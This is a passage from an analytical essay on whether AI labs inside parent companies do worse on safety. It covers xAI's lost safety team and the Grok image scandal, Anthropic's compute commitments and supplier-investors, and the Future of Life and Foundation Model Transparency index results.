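xAI changed from an independent lab to part of a larger company while Musk remained in charge, so it might seem to offer a direct test of what a parent company does. But most of the known damage to its safety work came first. A former employee told The Verge that xAI had let its safety team go and had little safety review left, and partly blamed this for the turn of its chatbot, Grok, towards sexual content. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," the person said in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. According to TechCrunch's *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*, people had used Grok to make more than a million sexualised images, some of them of real women and children.

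A second former employee said that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. Musk answered that safety was everyone's job at xAI and did not need a separate department. The two former employees were unnamed and may have left on bad terms, but Musk did not dispute in his answer that xAI lacked a dedicated team, and the images are on the public record.

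At least 11 engineers and two co-founders announced their departures in the week after SpaceX said it was buying the lab. One of those co-founders, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety, according to Fortune (2026). Musk suggested that the departures were part of a reorganisation. The purchase may have prompted some people to leave, but it could not have caused the earlier loss of the safety team.

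xAI's published safety work did not recover under SpaceX. In evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team at the lab. xAI had updated its safety framework, but its procedures did not link dangerous test results to release decisions, and it published no results on whether its models could speed up AI research. That spring it did not return the institute's survey, which it had answered for several earlier editions.

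xAI fell in the institute's ranking from fourth place in December 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported a grade in the D range, to seventh place and an F in July 2026. The institute had meanwhile added measures of serious incidents and military use, so part of the fall may reflect the Grok images, which came before the sale. xAI is therefore a poor test of the effect of ownership and a better test of the effect of leadership, since Musk stayed after the owner changed and the weaknesses persisted.

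### Dependence on investors and chip suppliers

Even a lab without a parent company has to get its chips from someone. When Anthropic filed to go public, it had agreed to $417 billion in future leases of compute and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at about $800 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, annual revenue would be about $67 billion, so the leases alone equal more than six years of revenue. Anthropic expects to grow quickly, and the payments are spread over many years, but it made those agreements assuming it would keep selling better models.

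Some of the suppliers are also investors. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to help finance it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which reduced the amount Anthropic could still request from it under an earlier agreement from $20 billion to $10 billion. Google therefore makes money when Anthropic succeeds, even though its Gemini competes with Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft is similarly an investor, supplier and competitor to OpenAI.

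Google and Amazon hold shares in Anthropic that carry almost no votes. The two companies cannot appoint Anthropic's managers, order it to release a model or move its safety team, all of which a parent company can do to its own lab. If chips run short, Anthropic also has contracts for its supply, while Google DeepMind's researchers have no such contracts.

The contracts also put financial pressure on independent labs, which can reject a supplier's advice but can't put off paying their bills for long. Anthropic owes its payments whether or not it has a new model to sell, while a lab inside Alphabet can miss a deadline without falling behind on payments.

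### What the safety and transparency scores can show

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest recent comparison of these companies. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies on the evidence, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas. A score of 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

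| Company | Parent company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | None | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Lab is inside Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | None | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | SpaceX, since 2026 | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | None | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | None | F | 0.33 |

The two best and the two worst companies all have no parent. The five companies without a parent average 1.32, and the four labs inside larger companies average 1.21. This small gap depends on how xAI is classified, since it had belonged to SpaceX for only about four months when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Because there are only nine companies, counting xAI as independent is enough to reverse the order, giving 1.21 for the independent labs and 1.40 for the others. DeepSeek is also hard to classify, because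 it grew out of a hedge fund.

The scores also depend on what companies disclose. The five companies that returned the institute's survey took the top five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more to credit and is itself an indicator. The institute says it often cannot tell poor safety work from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume official reports are true. It is also a campaigning organisation that worries about extreme risks, so its choice of indicators probably favours a lab whose founders share that concern.

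The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a narrower purpose, which is to score companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, models and effects on the world. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave IBM 95 and xAI and the image company Midjourney 14 each, with the largest AI labs in between. The average across 13 companies was 40, well below the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

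These results do not support the idea that a parent company makes a lab secretive. IBM, a very large company that builds its own models, came first, while xAI was still independent when it tied for last. According to Stanford HAI, the index's researchers concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it. Some of the difference in scores may come from how the researchers gathered the evidence. Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted their own reports, while the researchers had to prepare those for Anthropic, Alibaba and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

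Customers seem to matter more than owners. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell only to businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest on questions about data and the other resources behind a model. A bank that buys a model may have to explain to regulators where the training data came from, and it can switch suppliers if the current one won't tell it. Someone using a free chatbot has no such leverage. But four companies are a small group, and high marks for disclosure do not show that a model is safe or that anyone delayed a launch to make it safer.
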